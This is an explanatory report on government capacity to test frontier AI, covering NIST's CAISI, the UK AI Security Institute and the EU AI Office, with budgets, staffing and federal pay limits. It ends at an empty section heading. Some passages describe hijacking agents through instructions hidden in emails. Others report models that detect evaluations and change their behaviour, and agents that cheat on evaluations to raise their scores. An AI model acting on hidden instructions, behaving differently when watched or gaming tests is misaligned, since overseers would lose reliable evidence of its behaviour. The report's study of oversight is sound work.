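# Government technical capacity for AI oversight, and how it compares with industry expertise

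## What government AI testers do, and what matching industry would mean

Government technical capacity for AI oversight is the ability of public bodies to examine advanced AI systems with their own staff, computing power and access to the models. Several governments began building this capacity in 2023. The best-known bodies they created are a center inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. The companies that make the models employ far more of the relevant experts than these bodies do. How much that matters depends on what the public testers are meant to do.

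### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a frontier model in 2024 but had fallen far behind by 2026. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, three US agencies are to develop a secret test, and one of them, the National Security Agency, will use it to decide which new models count as frontier models.

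An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a typical one, DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with NIST's center. DualChem is a benchmark, a standardized test for comparing models, with 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which got about half the questions right; the best got about 67 percent. Many of the questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful or a dangerous material. Scale also looked at behavior and found that the models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use.

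Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described how its center red-teamed AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in other software. Staff built an imitation of Google's office suite, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tried to hijack agents working inside it. To hijack an agent, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows it instead of doing what the user wants. The center has since automated the search with a program that evolves attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

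In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. The US and UK institutes did this together in 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing before release is useful because a developer can fix a safeguard or delay a launch much more easily than it can recall a model that millions of people already use. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of pre-release access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had 90 days.

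### Two advisers and an enforcer

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, specializes in measurement. It calibrates instruments, keeps time, and supplies reference materials of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. It also helps industry write technical standards, which are mostly voluntary unless another authority makes them binding. NIST does not regulate. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's overview page for AI, lists research, testing, guidelines, standards and the spread of good practice, but not enforcement.

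The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, under President Biden. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) describes the institute as a testing ground of sorts for new models and reports that it worked with companies on evaluation and standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, dates the institute's first formal agreements with developers (Anthropic and OpenAI) to August 2024.

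Under President Trump the institute has changed its name twice. In May 2025 Axios expected a new name that kept the word "safety", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose one without it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST dates the institute's re-establishment under that name to June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave as the reason that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center now has an unusual mix of duties for a testing body. It kept its work on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, took on assessments of foreign rivals' systems, and got the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome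 and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

The later name change followed an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The official reason is that the old term implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The exact date of the center's renaming is harder to establish, but NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, already uses the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center's duties barely changed. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's 2025 mandate almost word for word, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and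 drops the references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Most of the center's published work carries the older name, CAISI, which remains more convenient to use.

Developers work with CAISI under voluntary agreements. The center leads unclassified evaluations, writes guidelines and chairs a task force that includes security, energy and health agencies. It formally answers to NIST's director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

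The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also began in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release and reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Its research is broader than CAISI's mandate. Besides cyber misuse and safeguards, it covers alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as people intend), the control of systems that do not, and AI's influence on people's opinions. It also funds outside research and gives away testing software, including a toolkit called Inspect. The institute says it combines the authority of government with the expertise and agility of the private sector, but no statute lets it give orders to developers.

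Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, which advise, the EU AI Office enforces legal duties. The European Commission set it up in 2024 within its own digital department. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and the Commission can demand information and impose fines. The office also does policy work, including a code of practice that shows developers one way to comply.

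Advisers and enforcers need different kinds of expertise. An adviser has to convince ministers, or the developer's own engineers, who may welcome a free and competent bug report. An enforcer has to defend its findings against a company that has better data and a legal team. The enforcer therefore probably needs at least as much technical skill as the advisers, although it can compel some of the evidence.

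### Why an overseer needs its own experts

Information asymmetry means that a company knows things about its system that the overseer needs to know but doesn't. A developer knows what went into the training data, how its internal tests turned out, and how hard its staff tried to break the safeguards before declaring them sound. An outsider has to rely on what the developer chose to share and what testing reveals.

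Other industries have this problem in milder forms. The Associated Press story compares AI with cars. The US road safety agency crash-tests vehicles with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. It doesn't need the manufacturer's help, because anyone can buy the car. Nobody outside an AI company can get a model before release unless the company provides it.

Forced disclosure would sometimes solve this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, starting with the case of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's supreme court could not verify the method, which was a trade secret, so it allowed judges to use the scores only with written warnings and never as the deciding factor. But COMPAS is an ordinary statistical model that predicts only marginally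 better than untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access. In medicine, Rost cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorized more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most of these do one narrow job, and the agency's reviewers can still judge how well they do it.

Rost argues that disclosure is no longer enough once models reach the frontier. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior, and full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not solve this problem. Rost acknowledges that one analyst did all the rating in the comparison. The oversight arrangements for the most capable systems are also the newest and weakest, so Rost grants that six cases cannot show whether the trouble comes from the systems or the arrangements. Regardless of the ratings, disclosure helps only readers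 who can understand it, and fewer people can as systems become more complex.

Rost also uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability. Someone must be able to observe the conduct in question, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Observing and questioning need experts, but imposing consequences takes legal authority. A government could therefore hire excellent experts and still be unable to hold anyone to account, and without experts it could pass a strict law but be unable to tell whether a company had broken it.

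Interpreting even a simple test score takes expertise. A model that does well on a public test may have the skill being tested, or its training data may have included the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely circulated ones, improving more on the test than on the skill it measures. The problem is real, though Fenkell has a commercial interest in this advice because Scale sells evaluation services.

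### Three meanings of "match"

When people ask whether governments can match industry's expertise, they may have quite different standards in mind.

In the most literal sense, matching industry would mean having as many experts as the companies have, and equally good ones. That makes sense as a goal for a government that wants to build its own frontier models, but it is a strange target for oversight. Much of a developer's technical staff gathers data, runs huge computing clusters, trains the next model or turns the last one into products, and an overseer doesn't have to do any of this.

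Task competence is a lower bar. It means having enough skill to do the jobs that oversight consists of, and CAISI's teams show what some of those jobs are. One team attacks AI agents, others deal with cyber capabilities and with chemistry and biology, and another assesses the general abilities of American and foreign models. Another studies AI in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks measure what people suppose they do, and another manages agreements with companies and researchers. Total headcount is a poor measure of this kind of competence because the jobs require different specialists, and extra security engineers can't make up for the lack of a biologist.

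Independent checking is the ability to find out whether a company's claim is true without relying on the company's own tests or interpretation. Suppose a developer says its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a chemical weapon. To check that, an overseer has to choose its own questions, work out how to get the model's best performance, score the answers, and explain any difference between its result and the developer's.

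A government body can be competent at testing tasks without being able to check a developer's claims independently, and the reverse is also possible. It may have first-rate chemists and a good test, but get only a few days with an early version of the model, using settings the developer picked. More hiring would not help, because the body lacks access. Or five people with full access may conclusively settle one claim about one model while the rest of the field goes unmonitored.

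### Checking a claim and building a model

Checking an AI model can take far fewer people than building one, partly because the tester starts with a finished model. Tests can also be reused. Once the 600 DualChem questions existed, Scale could put them to 30 models about as easily as to three. And a single counterexample can refute some claims, such as a company's claim that its safeguards block every request for a certain kind of malware. The tester needs only one working bypass to show that this is false, and does not need to know how the company built the safeguards.

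Safety claims, though, are mostly claims that something will not happen, and these are much harder to confirm than to refute. Suppose testers make *n* independent attacks, each with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 failed attacks in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about one attack in a hundred succeeds. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 succeeds, testers need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row. Machines can do most of that work, which shifts the cost from salaries to computing power.

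The calculation also assumes that the testers' attacks are as good as those of real attackers, and repeating tests can't make up for a lack of skill. NIST found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt to its defenses. Less skilled testers therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

Checking takes even more work when the model interferes with the test. If a model behaves well because it has recognized an evaluation, more questions of the same kind will only produce more good behavior. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat on standardized evaluations to get a higher score. Testers then have to review the record of what the agent did instead of relying on the score, and they have to know the task well enough to recognize a shortcut.

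Some answers are hard to grade. A chemist can grade a student's synthesis quickly, but may need a laboratory and several weeks to check a route that a model proposes and no one has tried. In such a field, the overseer needs specialists about as good as the company's, even if it needs only a few. Other claims can't be checked from the model's answers, however skilled the tester is. If a developer says it kept certain data out of training, or followed its own safety procedure before release, testers need to see its records.

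## Budgets and staff numbers

Checking a model may take far fewer people than building one, but the UK and US fund this work at very different levels. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (the researchers and engineers who build, run or interpret evaluations), as well as policy and operations staff. In the US, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

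Most other countries' institutes are small too. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average AI safety institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen people. It gives no source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. If they are right, the United States produces the best models but has a testing body with only an average budget.

The most detailed public numbers come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST counts its staff in positions and full-time equivalents (FTEs). A position is a post that the agency may fill, and an FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so a post that stays empty for the first six months counts as one position but half an FTE.

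| Body | Period | Money | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, whole agency | FY2026 | $1,847.1 million | 2,729 positions, 2,547 FTE | NIST |
| NIST's AI budget line | FY2025 | $51.0 million | 81 positions, 67 FTE | NIST |
| NIST's AI budget line | FY2026 | $56.0 million | 93 positions, 82 FTE | NIST |
| NIST's AI budget line | FY2027 (request) | $73.0 million | 127 positions, 111 FTE | NIST |
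| CAISI | FY2026 | up to $10 million, plus part of a loan | less than a third of UK AISI's | Federal Budget IQ, Transformer |
| CAISI | FY2027 (request) | $27 million | 34 new positions | NIST |
| UK AISI | each financial year | £66 million | more than 100 technical staff, plus others | AI Security Institute |
| Average AI safety institute | 2026 | about $10 million | a few dozen | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |

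The EU AI Office is hard to compare with these bodies because its staff write policy and enforce the AI Act as well as supervise models. Its total headcount would be a poor guide to how many people there could test a model.

### CAISI's share of NIST's AI money

Most of the $56 million on NIST's AI line pays for work other than testing frontier models, such as guidelines, standards and research on how to measure AI systems. NIST puts CAISI's existing base funding at $11 million, about a fifth of the line.

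That is $1 million more than Congress set aside, probably because of an adjustment for inflation. NIST added $0.947 million to the whole AI budget line to cover rising costs, and it wants another $16.053 million for CAISI. Together with the original $10 million, these amounts equal the $27 million that NIST says CAISI would have in FY2027.

The $10 million is also a maximum. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement but set no minimum for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received the same amount in each of the two previous years. The models it tests improved greatly over that period.

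Even so, a shortage of money can't have been the only thing holding back NIST's AI work. In FY2025 the agency had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, and its 81 positions provided only 67 full-time years of work. For FY2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, well above that year's appropriation, which suggests that it was carrying unspent money forward. These figures cover the whole AI line, so CAISI may have spent all of its own share, but they show that an agency can be short of experts even when it has money to hire them.

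### Why some sources say $15 million

Some sources put CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is also defensible because it includes money from a loan. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for a much larger CAISI, the center received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for improvements to agencies' technology. The loan covers FY2025 and FY2026, so $5 million counts toward each year.

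The $15 million figure better reflects what CAISI could spend in FY2026. It includes a loan that will run out and would normally have to be repaid, so $10 million is a better measure of what CAISI can count on. The fund lent the money for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and working out how federal agencies can adopt AI safely, which is a narrower purpose than CAISI's full mandate. IFP counts the loan in the budget because the work overlaps.

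NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" in FY2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. This may be the first part of the loan, but the accounts list no similar transfer for FY2026. If the second part came late or not at all, CAISI had less than $15 million in FY2026.

The same loan explains most of the disagreement about how far the US is behind the UK. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times", and 8.8 times $10 million. ABC News uses the $10 million figure and says CAISI gets about one-eighth of the UK budget, which is close enough given rounding and exchange-rate changes.

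Neither the funding ratio nor the staff ratio is a good measure of how much more testing the UK can do. The UK institute has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, so some of its extra funding pays for research elsewhere. This may partly explain why the reported gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding.

### The fight over 2027

For FY2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million to research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST promises eight public testing reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029 those numbers would be 12 and five.

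In the first year that comes to about $4 million for each extra report, though the money also pays for equipment, research and tests that CAISI can use again. The bigger problem with the target is that the center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, so it could do all the extra testing and still miss the target.

The request looks more generous next to the rest of NIST's budget. The administration wants to cut the agency's total budget from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from one-time projects that Congress added, but quantum science, biotechnology and most of the agency's other research would also lose money. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, all but two of NIST's budget programs would shrink, and AI is the main exception.

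Congress has not agreed to any of this yet. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House version of the spending bill 32–28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $725 million for research, excluding community projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is about $4 million less than the administration requested for the same account. The account pays for all of NIST's laboratories, so the total doesn't determine how much CAISI would get.

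The new fiscal year began on October 1 without a full-year budget. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that a temporary measure is keeping agencies open until December 11. The most likely next step is another temporary measure at existing funding levels. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected it to last until February or March. CAISI could therefore be almost halfway through the fiscal year before it learns whether it can fill the new posts.

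Members of Congress have also proposed larger sums in separate bills, but these bills would only authorize spending up to a set amount. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law, would authorize $20 million a year. That is double CAISI's current appropriation but $7 million less than the administration requested.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the bill in June, and its record of the meeting shows that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it. FedScoop reports that Obernolte said it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer cites a House rule that stopped the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both may explain the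 withdrawal. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says only that the committee put off changes to the funding.

Democrat Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment too, on appropriations and loan reimbursement. Obernolte had also co-drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorize $100 million for CAISI. Nobody had introduced it when Transformer published its article.

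### A smaller agency around the center

While Congress debates CAISI's budget, NIST, the agency that houses it, has lost a large share of its staff. Kevin Stine, who runs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, says NIST has shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office in January 2025 (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). The laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, almost a quarter of its staff, and has 289 left.

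Using federal personnel data, Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found that NIST's workforce fell by 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the whole federal civilian workforce. Only about 80 of the more than 700 people who left NIST used the deferred resignation program, which kept paying people for months after they agreed to quit. The data show no completed layoffs at NIST through formal reductions in force. NIST also replaced few of the people who left. Across the science agencies Zhang studied, new hires in 2025 made up no more than 2 percent of staff.

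On paper, NIST protected AI and cut elsewhere. Its AI line rose from 81 positions in FY2025 to 93 in FY2026, while the research account that contains it fell from 2,675 to 2,450. The government's AI testers therefore did not necessarily lose a quarter, or even a sixth, of their people. Stine also said that the staff losses had forced the laboratory to concentrate on a narrower set of priorities, with critical and emerging technologies at the top.

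The losses can still hurt CAISI indirectly. Much of the Information Technology Laboratory's AI work overlaps with CAISI's, and the laboratory has long experience of testing computer security. A small center can borrow a specialist from a large laboratory for a few weeks far more easily than it can recruit one, but only if the laboratory has someone to spare.

NIST's program for checking encryption products illustrates how a staff shortage can affect a testing service. The last 30 checks took an average of 348 days, and much of the work was junior staff reading hundreds of pages of technical documents. NIST has cut the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but program manager David Hawes said it had done so "in spite of the loss" of staff. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so even a six-month queue would make pre-deployment testing pointless.

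### How many people a budget buys

IFP estimated what CAISI would need by listing the tasks the administration has given it, judging how many people each would take, and adding other costs. It arrived at $26 million a year for a "limited" CAISI and $84 million for an "equipped" one. The $84 million is close to the UK institute's budget.

The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and the cost of running an office, which gives about $350,000 a person. It then adds a further 10 percent for other overhead. On top of that total, it adds 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. So the full cost of one person is

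$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000.

Dividing a budget by this number shows how many staff it can support. These results use the rates in IFP's text, not its published task-by-task spreadsheet.

NIST's request can be used to test them because it lists the salary for each of the 34 new posts and breaks down the other costs. NIST assumes the posts will be empty for a quarter of the first year. If they were filled all year and the other costs stayed the same, the expansion would cost about $17.7 million, or $522,000 a person.

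| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff at IFP's rates | Staff at NIST's planned costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's FY2026 appropriation | 22 | 19 |
| $15 million | the same, plus half the loan | 33 | 29 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 | 38 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" CAISI | 57 | 50 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI | 185 | 161 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 | 192 |

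The two columns are fairly close, but partly by coincidence. Salaries for the 34 posts average about $146,000, well below IFP's figure, because NIST plans to hire at several levels and pays support staff less. IFP admits that its single rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

NIST would instead spend about 40 percent of its requested increase on contracts, grants and services from other organizations, whereas IFP's rates leave less than 9 percent of the budget for contracts and grants. Another 23 percent of NIST's increase would go to equipment, communications and utilities, probably including some computing, which takes up about 7 percent of IFP's budget. If NIST has judged its needs correctly, IFP has overestimated how many people a given sum can support.

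IFP's multiplier of 1.8 is better supported. In NIST's plan, the costs it is meant to cover come to 1.6 times salaries, or 2.6 times if equipment, communications and utilities are included.

IFP also assumes that CAISI can use a set of tests for many years before it needs a major update, so the staff who built the tests could move on to running them. This seems optimistic. Models can overfit to tests or recognize them, so a good test may stop giving reliable results long before its subject stops being relevant. CAISI would then need to keep most of its test builders working on new tests.

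IFP also budgets few people for evaluating general abilities, on the assumption that industry already does this well. This saves money but makes CAISI somewhat less independent, because a center that leaves these tests to companies can't check the results they report. IFP says in a footnote that CAISI should still run and review such tests as an independent evaluator.

The published parts of IFP's estimate also add up to slightly less than its total. The four groups of tasks cost $52 million, which pays for about 149 people at $350,000 each. IFP says it allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. Even at one for every six, and with overhead, contracts and computing added, the total is about $79 million rather than $84 million. IFP does describe its figure as "up to" $84 million, and a 6 percent difference hardly matters when the center has $10 million.

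### What the limited version would do

IFP's $26 million version would cost almost exactly what the administration has requested. It would run CAISI's core tests on new American and foreign models, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would also write basic standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would not have the staff to run hackathons, work with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, or help companies protect their models from theft.

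At IFP's rates this version would have 57 people, about 50 of them in technical and policy work. CAISI has about half a dozen teams, so each would have around eight. Eight good people with proper access could do a lot on a narrow job, such as checking whether a developer's safeguards against chemical weapons hold. They would struggle if several developers released models in the same month, which now happens regularly.

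The $84 million is therefore a poor estimate of what independent checking alone would cost. About a fifth of the staff costs in IFP's four groups pay for sharing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. This work may be worthwhile, but a country could leave it to another agency and still test models well. But IFP says research on backdoors and resistance to attack could absorb many more people before the returns diminished, so a government that wanted to lead in those fields could easily spend more than $84 million.

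By the same arithmetic, CAISI could currently support about 19 to 33 people with $10 million to $15 million. This estimate fits with Transformer's statement that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. The actual headcount could differ, since CAISI may have staff on loan from other agencies who don't appear in its budget, and ABC News reports that it has had departures.

### Comparing with company teams

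These numbers would be hard to compare with the sizes of the safety and evaluation teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because companies can define such teams very differently. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and someone who tests whether the refusals hold both work on safety, but only the tester does a job like CAISI's. An engineer who builds evaluation software may spend half the week measuring dangerous abilities and the other half measuring whether the next product is better at coding.

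Company evaluators also get a lot of help from colleagues outside their team. They can ask the people who trained the model why it behaves oddly, and they can use tools built for other purposes. A government team of the same size has to build or buy much of this itself, so it would still have less capacity. Each company also mainly has to test its own models, while CAISI and UK AISI have to keep up with every company's.

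## Where AI experts work and what they are paid

A better-funded testing body still has to find people to hire, and companies already employ most of the candidates. Two common measures of this concentration are where new AI PhDs take their first jobs and what share of important models companies develop. Industry is far ahead of government on both, but neither measures how many people could do oversight work.

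### First jobs of new AI PhDs

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a survey covering new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 288 of them (63 percent) went into industry, 145 (32 percent) into academia and nine (2 percent) into government. The other 4 percent or so were self-employed, out of work or doing something else.

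Government hired nine new AI PhDs in 2024, its highest figure since the series began in 2010. Over those 15 years it hired 77, while industry hired 2,263, about 29 times as many. The nine could have gone to any public employer in two countries, such as a weapons laboratory or a weather service, so it's quite possible that none of them were hired to test frontier models.

Industry's lead has recently shrunk. Among graduates who entered one of the three sectors, its share fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024. (The 63 percent above is lower because it also counts graduates who entered none of them.) The number of these graduates rose by 80 over the same period, with academia accounting for 66 of the increase, industry eight and government six. The number entering industry was therefore roughly flat, but Stanford HAI mistakenly states in one of its headline findings that the industry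 share "has stayed flat".

The size of the pool depends heavily on what counts as an AI degree. The survey covers about 460 new PhDs in 2024. Stanford HAI also uses federal education data, which covers a much wider list of majors, including computer programming and applied mathematics. By that count, the United States alone produced about 6,000 PhDs in AI software fields. Nonresidents earned 55 percent of those degrees. CAISI hires only US citizens, so more than half of these graduates are ineligible at any salary.

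### Who builds the models

Companies dominate model building even more than they dominate hiring. The research group Epoch AI recorded 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 92 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Companies and universities made five more together, and universities made one on their own. Three companies accounted for 42 notable models, with 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba.

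Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or many citations. A big release from a famous company probably meets those criteria more easily than a clever small model from a university department. The 92 percent figure is therefore a better guide to who makes the models that CAISI and UK AISI most need to test than to industry's share of all AI research.

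A count of models is a poor measure of workforce size, since one company may need a thousand engineers for a single release and another may need fifty, but it does show where people can get experience building such systems. Outsiders can't replace that experience with reading, because developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of some of their most resource-intensive models.

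### What people learn by training frontier models

Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows a lot that no degree teaches. They have seen training runs fail, and they have a sense of which weaknesses a bit more training would fix and which are more fundamental. Most of this knowledge helps with building models, but some also helps with testing them.

A tester has to find out what a model can do at its best, which depends on the software and instructions around it. IFP says that finding the best setup takes experimentation. Testers then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. People who have spent years watching models in training will usually do this faster and miss less. IFP also says that companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities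 secret from competitors, and that even what is public circulates mostly among experts.

PhD statistics are almost useless for measuring this kind of knowledge. A graduate who joins a bank counts as industry but may never work on a frontier model, while some of the best engineers at AI companies have no doctorate. The statistics also cover only first jobs, so they miss later moves, including some into government. A recent job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, mentions colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Their inside knowledge will go out of date, probably within a year or two, but a team with a few such people is much better off than a team with none.

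The testing bodies don't require doctorates either. For a job assessing frontier models, CAISI asked for a year of specialized experience in machine learning or software engineering. For a cyber evaluation job, it asked for a bachelor's degree with enough computing and mathematics, plus experience finding and exploiting security flaws. Many people who could do the second job work for security firms or the military, and aren't included in any count of AI researchers.

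The concentration is therefore real, but it matters more for some jobs than for others. It is most serious for testers who need to know how companies train and improve their newest models, and much less serious for a chemist who grades a model's answers about synthesis.

### The federal pay ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees in the US are on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades with ten steps each. An employee's salary is the national rate for their grade and step plus a percentage that depends on the local labor market. In the Washington area, this locality pay adds 33.94 percent. The total can't exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That limit was $195,200 in 2025 and is $197,200 in 2026.

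The limit wipes out the difference between the top five steps of GS-15, the highest grade. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, lists a starting salary of $169,279 for that grade in Washington. From step 6 to step 10 everyone gets $197,200. Without the limit, step 10 would pay

$164,301 × 1.3394 ≈ $220,065,

so the most experienced people lose almost $23,000 a year.

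CAISI also has an office in downtown San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. Locality pay there is 46.34 percent, the highest in the country, but the same pay limit applies, and a GS-15 employee would reach it at step 3. At the top of the scale, the government therefore pays nothing extra for working in one of the most expensive cities in the US, where competition for AI researchers is also strongest.

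The scale also rises slowly. The Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) put the general raise at 1 percent and kept locality percentages at 2025 levels. My Federal Retirement, a website for federal employees, projects no increase in the regular scale for 2027, though the official rates are not out yet.

NIST has its own system of broad pay bands, which replace the General Schedule's grades and steps. In its pay chart (NIST, 2026), scientists and engineers in the Washington area earn $85,447 to $133,142 in band III, $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V. Band IV covers the same work as GS-13 and GS-14.

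The bands let managers offer a strong candidate a salary well above the bottom of the band and then raise it for good performance, without waiting for the next step. This can help a lot with talented researchers early in their careers, but it doesn't help with senior researchers, because band V has the same $197,200 maximum as the General Schedule.

CAISI's own vacancies follow these bands. In February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200, the full range of bands IV and V. Less senior testing work pays much less. The next month, NIST's *AI TEVV Developer Job in Gaithersburg, MD* (2026) offered $57,736 to $101,097 for a post in the Information Technology Laboratory. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

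### Ways to pay above the ceiling

IFP argues that CAISI will need to pay its senior researchers and team leads more than the GS-15 limit. It suggests two legal ways to do this: the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs outside the ordinary competitive hiring rules, and senior-level (SL) and scientific (ST) posts.

The SL and ST posts raise the salary limit only modestly. Their 2026 salaries run from $151,661 to $209,600, or to $228,000 at agencies with a certified system for judging staff performance, and locality pay doesn't apply. The higher maximum is $30,800, or about 16 percent, above the GS limit. Agencies with a certified system can also pay up to $292,300 in total, including bonuses.

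NIST has a more generous option that few other agencies have. Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*) lets it hire scientific, engineering and professional staff without following the usual rules on appointments and pay. It can set their basic salary as high as the Vice President's, which is officially $292,300 for 2026. But NIST's director may appoint only 15 people this way, and the authority expires on August 9, 2027, five years after Congress created it.

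Fifteen people is hardly anything for an agency of NIST's size. For CAISI, whose budget supports perhaps 19 to 33 people, it could be half the staff or more. It would also be fairly cheap. Raising 15 salaries from the GS limit to the Vice President's rate would cost

15 × ($292,300 − $197,200) ≈ $1.43 million

a year, before any increase in benefits. That is about 14 percent of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, or 5 percent of the $27 million that the administration has requested for it.

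CAISI is unlikely to get all 15 places, because NIST's other laboratories also want expensive specialists in fields such as quantum computing and chip manufacturing. The authority also expires soon enough to worry candidates, since anyone thinking of leaving a company in early 2027 would want to know whether Congress was going to renew it.

Hiring experts as consultants doesn't solve the pay problem. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists a maximum of $629.84 a day, which is the top GS-15 rate without locality pay. Managers can justify paying more than the minimum to match an expert's private-sector earnings, but the published range ends at that maximum. A full-time consultant on the top rate would earn about $164,000 a year, less than a new GS-15 employee in Washington.

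Congress could also exempt CAISI from the general limits altogether, as it has done for several financial regulators.

### Britain's technical allowance

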